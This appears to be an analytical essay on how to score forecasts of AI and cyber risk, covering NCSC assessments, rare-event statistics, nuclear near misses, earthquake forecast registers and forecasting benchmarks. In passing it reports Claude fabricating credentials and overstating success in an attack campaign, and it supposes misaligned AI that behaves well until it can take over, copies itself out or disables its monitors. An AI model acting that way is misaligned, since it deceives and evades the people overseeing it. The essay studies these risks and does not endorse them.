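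The government's earlier judgement that AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" did better. Under the broad definition, with a deadline of 31 December 2025, it resolves "no" and scores 0.09. Sysdig described its case from July 2026 as the first documented ransomware operation of its kind. In an earlier campaign, Anthropic's Claude did 80% to 90% of the work but sometimes made up credentials or exaggerated its success, according to AI Magazine (2026). The government and the NCSC gave the same odds for similar events, and their forecasts differed mainly in that the NCSC's ran for up to two more years.

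### Old techniques or new ones

The agency's judgement about existing techniques could become the question "By 31 December 2026, will the NCSC report that the AI-assisted attacks it has seen mostly exploit familiar kinds of weakness?", with a probability of 85%. In November the NCSC reported that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", though AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. The question therefore resolves "yes", and the forecast scores 0.02.

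The agency is judging its own forecast here, which is a weakness. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* provides an outside view, describing an AI attacker stealing and reusing credentials much as a person would. Sophos sells defences against familiar attacks, so it isn't neutral either. The annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, but this is weaker evidence because it includes attacks that didn't involve AI.

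The answer changes if attacks *on* AI systems count. In the same assessment, the agency called the AI systems that organisations install an "additional threat vector" that attackers would almost certainly exploit. They might use software flaws or prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into text that an AI system reads. JADEPUFFER got in through a tool for building AI applications. If the question is whether attackers will avoid every route that AI has created, the answer is "no" and the score is 0.72. The agency probably didn't mean this by "novel threat vectors", but its wording allows that reading.

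### How the scores change

The fifth rewritten judgement is about open-source models: "On 31 December 2025, will an open-source model lead a ranking of AI models named in advance?" A forecast of 15% scores 0.02, because commercial models were still ahead.

| Judgement | Probability | Outcome in the version kinder to the authors | Score | Outcome in the harsher version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
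| Automated hacking by 2025 | 30% | No | 0.09 | Same | 0.09 |
| Open-source models ahead by 2025 | 15% | No | 0.02 | Same | 0.02 |
| More and worse attacks over two years | 97.5% | Yes | 0.00 | Same | 0.00 |
| Automated advanced attacks by 2027 | 30% | No, so far | 0.09 | Yes | 0.49 |
| Existing techniques, not new ones | 85% | Yes | 0.02 | No | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | | 0.27 |

An average score of 0.05 would be excellent, while 0.27 is worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. The whole difference comes from the wording of two questions. The choice of midpoints matters much less. If an "unlikely" event happens, the forecast scores between 0.42 and 0.56, depending on which probability in the yardstick's band is used. The forecast about an automated attack scores 0.09 under one definition of such an attack and 0.49 under the other.

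These scores therefore can't show whether British analysts are good at forecasting AI threats. Five judgements are too few, and anyone who rewrites them now knows how events turned out. One extra clause about zero-days excludes JADEPUFFER, and a writer who wanted to embarrass the agency could leave that clause out. The scores do show that the original wording allowed both results. A fairer test would give the old assessments to several people who don't follow cyber security, have them write the questions separately, and publish the full range of scores.

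The many "almost certain" judgements wouldn't add much to such a test. The six key judgements of May 2025 contain seven terms from the yardstick, and five of them are "almost certainly". If the event happens, a forecast of 97.5% scores 0.0006 and a rival's forecast of 95% scores 0.0025. Adding five correct "almost certain" judgements to the harsher column would halve its average to 0.13 without showing any more foresight. A scorer would need dozens of examples to find out whether the agency's "almost certain" means 97.5% or only 90%. In 40 judgements, there would be about one miss at 97.5% and about four at 90%.

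### Why the agency writes broadly

The NCSC could fairly object that getting people to protect themselves matters more to it than stating odds. When it announced the January 2024 assessment, it urged organisations and individuals to take protective measures. A company should install security updates promptly whether the chance of more attacks is 70% or 97.5%. In November 2026 the agency wrote that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so its advice would have been the same under any of the definitions above.

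Broad judgements also cover harms that narrow questions miss. For example, if a spy copies the plans of a fighter jet, the theft doesn't add to the losses the FBI records. Because the assessments draw on classified intelligence, very exact questions might also reveal what the agency can and can't detect.

This defence works well for most of the judgements, but less well for the one about automation. A hospital may be able to rely on staff who respond within hours if attackers need people to direct each step, but it may need automatic defences if they don't. The British government is now putting £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. To decide how early to start such a project, officials needed to know how likely automated attacks were and what the agency would count as one.

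Broad wording also doesn't guarantee that readers learn the intended probability. The 2026 annual review judges it "highly likely" (80–90%) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of the agency's own press release, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*, gives no probability. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presents the attacks as certain in its headline but uses "will likely" in its first sentence, which readers applying the yardstick would take to mean 55–75%.

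### A question for 2028

The agency could avoid the problem of hindsight by publishing a few exact questions with each assessment. It has just issued a new one, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. The ransomware judgement from the annual review could be the first to get this treatment:

"Will a ransomware attack using malware that an AI system directs while the malware is running disrupt a British operator of critical national infrastructure between 3 November 2026 and 31 December 2028?" The forecast probability is 85%. The question is resolved by findings the NCSC publishes by 31 December 2029. If the NCSC publishes nothing about a suspected case, three outside judges named in advance decide from public evidence.

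The agency may have meant something broader, such as counting failed attacks or malware that AI wrote but doesn't direct. Including AI-written malware would make a large difference, because by 2028 criminals may use AI to write most of their code, and then almost any ransomware attack would count. In that case 85% may be too low, but it is a much bolder forecast if the agency meant only malware that an AI system directs.

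## Rare and severe events

A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance is hard to score even if the question is perfectly worded. The catastrophe probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, a rival who said 0.1% will get a better score, even if 1% was right.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two people forecast a long series of unrelated disasters, each of which really has a 1% chance of happening. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%. The 1% forecaster's expected Brier score is better by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008 per question. The expected advantage on the log score is

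0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014.

Luck swamps both differences. The gap between the two people's Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.0018, which is 22 times the expected advantage. For the log score, the standard deviation is 0.23, or 16 times the expected advantage. Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation by √n, so the expected advantage reaches two standard errors when

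n = (2 × standard deviation / expected advantage)².

That is about 2,000 questions for the Brier score and 1,100 for the log score. Even with that many, the better forecaster would lead by at least two standard errors only about half the time.

The log score needs fewer questions because it penalizes confident misses more heavily, so fewer disasters are enough to put the 1% forecaster ahead. But there is a 13% chance that none of 200 questions ends in disaster, and then the 0.1% forecaster does better on both scores.

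The quarterly bulletin of 50 questions described earlier would reach 1,100 questions in five and a half years if every question were about an independent 1% risk. With the correlations assumed in that example, it would need more than 35 years. Telling a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk takes about ten times as many questions.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is very low. By the rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial, p, could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After 300 releases of AI models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be 1%. Ruling out an annual risk above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

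The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. A model far more capable than its predecessors may carry more risk, so the true limit for the next release could be higher than 3/n.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and prosecutors later put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

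*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the trial as an example of how the public judges forecasts mostly after disasters. If forecasters face scrutiny only when a disaster happens, their best strategy is to predict disaster every time. On a yes/no question that counts only if the answer is "yes", forecasters do best by reporting 100%, whatever they believe, because false alarms are never scored.

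Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, scattered around zero. One forecaster knew everything knowable in advance about each outcome. Another knew only how the outcomes were distributed overall. An "extremist" added 2.5 to the best possible forecast, a huge exaggeration, since only 5% of outcomes were above 1.64. The table gives each forecaster's average CRPS, the score for whole distributions (lower is better).

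| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the highest 5% of outcomes | All outcomes, weighted towards high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution only | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster but scores best when only the highest outcomes are counted. Selecting outcomes this way can also mislead with real data. When Lerch and colleagues looked only at the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest US inflation, four economic models all seemed to forecast inflation less accurately during the quarter itself than a year earlier.

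The problem shrinks when outcomes are highly predictable, because the best forecaster's predictions are then close to the extreme outcomes too. AI disasters are unlikely to be that predictable.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome biases an evaluation, even if nobody intends to reward exaggeration. If an agency looks only at the probabilities it gave to incidents that happened, its forecasts will look too low even if they were perfectly calibrated. It can avoid this bias by grouping forecasts by the probability it gave, as a reliability diagram does.

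The last column of the table uses threshold weighting, the method suggested earlier for cybercrime losses, which is a proper way to emphasise extremes. It scores forecasts only at thresholds above 1.64, but does so for every outcome, including ordinary ones.

If a programme counted only thresholds of $100 billion or more, forecasters who exaggerated the risk of disaster would be penalised in every year that losses stayed below $100 billion. For example, if losses came to $30 billion, someone who had given a 20% chance of exceeding $100 billion would get a penalty of 0.04 at that threshold, while someone who had said 2% would get 0.0004.

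But weighting can't make up for a lack of disasters in the data. In simulations where no outcome passed the threshold, weighted scores favored the forecast that gave extremes the lower probability, even if it was wrong. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad. When one of two competing forecasts is exactly right, theory limits how well any test can identify it, and the ordinary log score already comes close to that limit. A better scoring formula therefore won't help much, and forecasters need more events to learn from, which means using milder ones.

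### A ladder of severity thresholds

The simplest approach is to ask the same question at several levels of harm, since the lower levels resolve "yes" more often. The answers can also reveal odd beliefs before any of the questions resolve. Someone who gives a 30% chance of at least $10 billion in damage and a 0.001% chance of at least $100 billion thinks the larger loss is 30,000 times less likely, and should be able to explain why.

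The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, uses such a ladder for the cumulative harm from AI-related incidents. Deaths, illness and economic damage can all count towards a threshold, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death.

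Others have chosen very different exchange rates between deaths and dollars. The top level of the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, which also appears in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, begins at a million deaths or $100 billion. That is $100,000 per death, 1/22 of AIRO's rate. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would reach the top level of the MIT scale but not AIRO's $220 billion threshold. An epidemic that killed 200,000 people would pass AIRO's threshold on deaths alone but not MIT's.

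The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* avoids the problem by rating ten kinds of harm separately, without treating their levels as equivalent. But this leaves no way to add up the harm from a disaster that both kills people and destroys property.

A combined threshold can also be met by events that have little to do with what readers fear. Hacking losses of $22 billion a year would add up to $220 billion in ten years without a single death. Predicting this correctly would show that forecasters understand cybercrime, but not that they can forecast epidemics. A programme that uses combined thresholds should therefore also publish separate forecasts for deaths and damage.

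Estimating how often the most severe incidents will occur from the number of less severe ones is also risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decade brings 20 AI incidents costing at least $1 billion, of which four cost at least $10 billion. If every tenfold increase in cost divides the number of incidents by five, the expected number is 0.8 above $100 billion and 0.16 above $1 trillion. If only two incidents had cost at least $10 billion, the divisor would be ten and the expected number above $1 trillion would be 0.02, an eighth of the first estimate.

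### Near misses at nuclear plants

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The US nuclear regulator then set up a programme to work out how close each incident at a plant comes to damaging the core.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plants must report certain failures, and reviewers screen 100 to 200 of these reports a year, discarding about 85%. For the rest, analysts usually enter the actual failures into a computer model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

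For example, suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is out for maintenance. If the other generator has a 4% chance of failing, and the staff then have a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time, the probability of core damage is 0.4%. (These numbers are invented.) The commission generally calls an incident a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

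The commission lists seven significant precursors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. One of them, with a 0.6% probability of core damage, was at Three Mile Island. The seven probabilities add up to 0.34, so a few more years like 1978 could be expected to bring a core damage accident.

Analysts calculated these figures only after the accident, which makes them less impressive as a warning than they look. A single incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California, with a probability of 30%, also accounts for nearly all of the total. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that the models used for incidents up to 1981 were acknowledged to be "less than adequate".

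The most recent significant precursor occurred in 2002. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors of any size, the fewest in any ten-year period, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A count of near misses is therefore a poor measure of danger, because a year with one serious incident can be worse than a year with 20 minor ones.

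Analysts could study AI incidents in the same way. For each case in which a Claude model broke into an outside system during testing, they could ask what else would have had to go wrong for the break-in to cause, say, a regional power failure. Nuclear analysts have a detailed model of each plant and long records of how often valves and generators fail. The main obstacle for AI is that nobody has an equivalent model of how an incident would grow into a catastrophe, so the final probability would rest largely on judgement.

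Companies could still measure some steps. A company could stage 200 harmless break-ins by its own models and record how many its monitoring system catches within an hour. Forecasters could predict that number and get a score within weeks. The estimate for the whole chain would remain unverified, as it does for nuclear plants, but fewer of its parts would be guesses.

### Registered earthquake forecasts

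Seismologists test forecasts by registering them before the earthquakes happen. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes a Californian experiment in which research teams used data from before 2006 to forecast the number of earthquakes in each small area and magnitude range over the next five years. An independent body, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), now keeps the registered models, supplies the data and publishes the scoring standards.

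The most informative forecast of those five years came from a fairly simple model, which assumes that larger earthquakes will occur where small ones have been common. The model used data on tremors of magnitude 2 and above, although the test counted only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above.

Other researchers then combined this simple model with competing models and adjusted the mixtures to fit the same five years. Several mixtures looked significantly better than the simple model. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested 16 of the mixtures on the 40 earthquakes that struck between 2011 and 2020, and found that none was significantly better than the simple model.

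The sample had only 40 earthquakes, so the mixtures may still be slightly better. Seven of the 40 struck near the town of Ridgecrest within three days in July 2019, which makes the sample effectively even smaller. But the result is a good reason to distrust any model of AI risk fitted to past incidents and never tested on new ones.

It also supports using small events to forecast larger ones, within limits. In *Supplementary material to "Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency"*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues found that lowering the minimum magnitude of the tremors used from 3 to 2 did not significantly improve next-day forecasts. Two of their test periods had only seven and six earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, and the models' scores fluctuated wildly at the start of each.

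Registered forecasts stay useful after a test ends because researchers can compare later methods with them. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer model with 27 registered ones from 2007 to 2018 and found that the newer model did better in most periods. But its forecasts were made with hindsight available, so this is weaker evidence than a registered test.

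A register for AI could collect research teams' forecasts of how many incidents will occur next year in each industry and range of losses. Seismologists would still have the advantage of instruments that detect small tremors without anyone having to report them. They also know that earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so they can use a count of small earthquakes to calculate the expected number of large ones. Nobody has established a comparable rule for AI incidents.

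### Pricing attacks that have never happened

Past events can't reveal every way AI could cause a disaster. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that some people invent detailed disaster scenarios and that insurers then estimate the probability and cost of each.

The US Treasury already does part of this for terrorism. Each year it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what they would lose. One scenario put a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 am on a Tuesday and specified the wind. These details let each insurer check which of its policies cover buildings and workers in the affected area.

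Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit suggest a similar exercise for AI in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026). The Treasury's 2026 scenario is already fairly close. In it, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

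These figures are losses *if* the attack happens. An attack that would cost $240 billion has an expected cost of $24 million a year if its annual probability is one in 10,000, and $2.4 billion a year if it is one in 100. The Treasury's exercise narrows down the loss but doesn't estimate the probability. It still helps with planning, because a government that knows a cloud failure would cost $50 billion can decide how much to spend on backups under several assumptions about how likely the failure is.

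*Dark Speculation* proposes that insurers, working independently of the scenario writers, estimate the probability too. This should help, because someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may well overestimate its probability. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers lack the data they need to price AI risks, namely how often losses occur and how large they are, so they have little to base a probability on.

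The detail that makes losses easier to estimate also complicates the probability, because the chance of that exact bomb going off on that corner is practically zero. Insurers would have to estimate the probability of a broader class of events, such as any radioactive bomb going off in a large American city, and then decide how typical the Atlanta scenario is.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit expect that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears of AI. It may do so for cyberattacks, where insurers have relevant experience. For a disaster unlike anything they have covered, a low estimate could just mean that insurers don't know how to model it.

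### Do small and large harms have the same causes?

Severity ladders, near misses and registered forecasts of small events all depend on the premise that large disasters mostly have the same causes as small ones. If that premise is false, a forecaster with an excellent record on small incidents can still have no insight into catastrophes.

The stuck valves are good evidence for the premise, since the same fault caused a minor incident at one plant and a meltdown at another. AI systems also share points of failure, because many companies use the same few models and cloud providers. A flaw that lets a hacker misuse one company's AI assistant may exist at thousands of others. Whether the result is a nuisance or a disaster could depend on how many companies the hacker attacks before somebody fixes the flaw.

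Supporters can also point to heavy-tailed losses, where a few events account for most of the harm. Earthquakes follow this pattern, and small and large ones come from the same physical process. If losses from AI incidents also followed a smooth curve from small to large, a common cause would be a natural explanation, but not the only one. Fraud could produce most of the small losses and software failures most of the large ones, and the combined curve might still look smooth. The curve also can't show whether some new kind of disaster could cause a larger loss than any so far.

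The premise is weakest for a takeover by a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If such a system were capable enough to plan ahead, it might behave well until it expected to succeed, so there would be no small takeovers to count. Developers might also make the record look better by training away visible misbehaviour without changing the system's goals.

Suppose ordinary accidents and misuse create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and the risk of a sudden takeover adds another 1%. Someone who extrapolated perfectly from smaller incidents would forecast 0.1%, when the true figure is about 1.1%. Their scores on the smaller incidents would not reveal the mistake.

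This argument assumes that misaligned systems would be patient and good at judging their chances. Less capable systems might act too early and fail, for example while trying to copy themselves to an outside server or disable the software that monitors them. These would be small versions of a takeover attempt, and forecasters could predict the number of such attempts that companies will report in a given year. A rise in that number would be a serious warning. A count of zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the systems had no such goals, that they were waiting, or that nobody had noticed their attempts.

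Forecasters should split a catastrophe into its possible causes and give each its own probability. They should also forecast the smaller incidents they would expect to see first. For a cyberattack on infrastructure, those might be shorter power cuts and failed intrusions. A good record of predicting these incidents is a reason to trust a forecaster's probability for the larger attack, but not their probability for an AI takeover that comes without warning.

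## Claims that cannot be checked in time

Philip Tetlock holds forecasters to account by defining an outcome, setting a deadline and waiting. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026) objects in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that all humans will die.

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that it might, and survival would be only weak evidence against them. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Suppose a reader thinks 10% and 0.1% are equally likely to be the right figure. After ten years of survival, the reader should still give 10% a 47% chance of being right (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999)).

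One argument for still giving weight to such long-run forecasts is that some forecasters are accurate on questions that resolve, and that their accuracy carries over to longer horizons and to AI. There is good evidence that some forecasters are accurate on resolved questions, but much weaker evidence that their accuracy carries over.

### Short-term accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute's test ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

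The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the institute said only that parity was likely.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams usually beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

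Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are mostly copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question, and an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much forecasters add beyond the price. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, always answering 50% scores 50 and submitting the displayed price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6, based on only 57 resolved market questions, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

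Long-run risks have no useful market price for models to rely on. Someone who bets on human extinction, for example, can't collect. When ForecastBench ran its own fairly basic models on market questions without showing them the price, they scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. More elaborate systems would probably do better, but their scores on market questions don't show by how much.

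Results from other contests are mixed. In August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment replies that Metaculus's professional forecasters have beaten AI systems in every quarterly Metaculus competition. Whichever group is slightly ahead, both are good at questions that resolve within months, which is all the first premise requires.

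### From short-term questions to long-run risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly designed to test the second premise. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about catastrophes by 2100. By 2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

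| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups sometimes overestimated change. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

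The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so a reader can't use the scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

Thirty-eight questions measure forecasting skill poorly, so the tournament may have found no correlation between skill and worry about extinction even though one exists. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), which a tournament of this size would detect only about half the time. Even a strong correlation would show only what skilled forecasters believe about extinction,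 which could be wrong.

Forecasts may also become less accurate over longer horizons. Sempere suggests that short-term forecasters learn habits that could mislead them later, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, and so a 5.4% chance of happening in the next three months. A forecaster who always says 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.054 on the three-month question, barely worse than the 0.051 for giving the right probability. But the event is about 99% likely to happen within 20 years, so a forecast of 0% on that question would be badly wrong. A long record of three-month questions would hardly reveal the problem.

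Skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions, such as the development of chatbots into agents, mostly came true. Most of its political and cultural predictions didn't, including a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on how governments and the public react as well as on what AI can do, so someone who predicts AI test scores well may still misjudge that chance.

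*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending track records to long-horizon questions an "open problem". It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The results would show who understands AI progress, but not whether that understanding helps with questions about 2100.

### Underestimating AI progress

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September OpenAI solved one by showing that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

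Many other forecasts were also too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems.

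A low forecast doesn't always reflect doubt about AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030. The median expert gave a probability of about 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts it. The rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the September proof can't settle the question before late 2028. Some forecasters may have expected a proof by 2030 but doubted that it would be accepted in time.

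Defenders of the forecasters can reply that a few surprises are weak evidence of poor skill. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and critics tend to remember the ones that happened. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds that even 100 questions are too few to reliably identify the most accurate forecasters.

The four AI surprises in the table also had a common cause, which was faster progress in language models. The probabilities would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but the ratio falls to about 3 to 1 if we count them as a single surprise of average size.

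This reply is a good defence of superforecasters' general skill, but a weaker one of their forecasts of AI capabilities, because the misses have continued for years. In a 2021–2023 experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, both experts and superforecasters had already underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. AI capabilities will therefore probably arrive earlier than these groups predict, although forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

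It doesn't follow that their estimates of extinction risk are too low by a similar factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks discussing why they disagreed. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet the two groups' median estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then were 0.12% and 20%, respectively.

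The two groups differed more about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Faster progress on tests is relevant to the first disagreement but provides little evidence about the other three.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Since long-run outcomes arrive too late, some researchers propose scoring forecasts against other people's answers. In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that people could then get feedback on a 25-year forecast within days.

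Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and expects the other team to study the evidence carefully and reach the same conclusion. The forecaster's best prediction of that team's median estimate is then also 4%. If the median turns out to be 3%, the prediction is off by one percentage point.

But a forecaster who expects the other team to overlook a danger and predict 1% does best by also predicting 1%. Both teams could even get perfect scores by choosing an obvious round number and doing no research. Karger and colleagues want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They call the results a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they also proved useful in other ways, such as predicting observable outcomes. They report that reciprocal and ordinary accuracy scores are highly correlated, at least in the short run. That is encouraging,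 but using it to justify trust in 25-year forecasts again requires assuming that what holds over short horizons also holds over long ones.

The choice of teams also determines which answer scores well. Sceptics from the 2023 project would score well by predicting 0.12% if they were judged against other sceptics' median, and the concerned participants would score equally well among themselves by predicting 20%. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict a chosen group's opinion, and that opinion is useful only if the group is right.

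Peer prediction is a broader family of methods that score people's answers against one another. It could help with judgements that have no official answer, such as whether an AI model's behaviour in a transcript was dangerous. If two reviewers read the same 100 transcripts and each flag ten as dangerous, with seven in common, they agree on 94 of the 100. Paying them for agreement alone would be a mistake, because two reviewers who flagged nothing would agree on all 100.

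One solution is to subtract the agreement expected between verdicts on *different* transcripts. This is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) for the honest reviewers, which leaves a score of 12 points, and 100% for the lazy reviewers, which leaves zero. Another method, Bayesian truth serum, asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

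These methods discourage lazy reviews but don't guarantee accurate ones. If both reviewers flagged every transcript that contained a swear word, they would score higher than the honest pair, although swearing may have nothing to do with danger.

### Early events that would change the estimate

Conditional trees, like Tetlock's clusters of narrow questions, use real events instead of other people's opinions. Researchers ask forecasters which events in the next few years would most change their estimate of a distant outcome, then write questions about those events. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned their answers into 75 questions. The distant outcome was AI helping to reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

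One question asks whether AI systems in any country will seriously restrict people's rights by 2030, for example by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year. The experts' average estimate of extinction risk was 17%. Suppose they also think (these numbers are invented) that such an event has a 30% chance of happening by 2030 if humanity is heading for extinction by AI, and a 5% chance if it isn't. If the event happens, Bayes' rule raises their estimate to

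(0.17 × 0.30) / (0.17 × 0.30 + 0.83 × 0.05) = 55%.

If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to

(0.17 × 0.70) / (0.17 × 0.70 + 0.83 × 0.95) = 13%.

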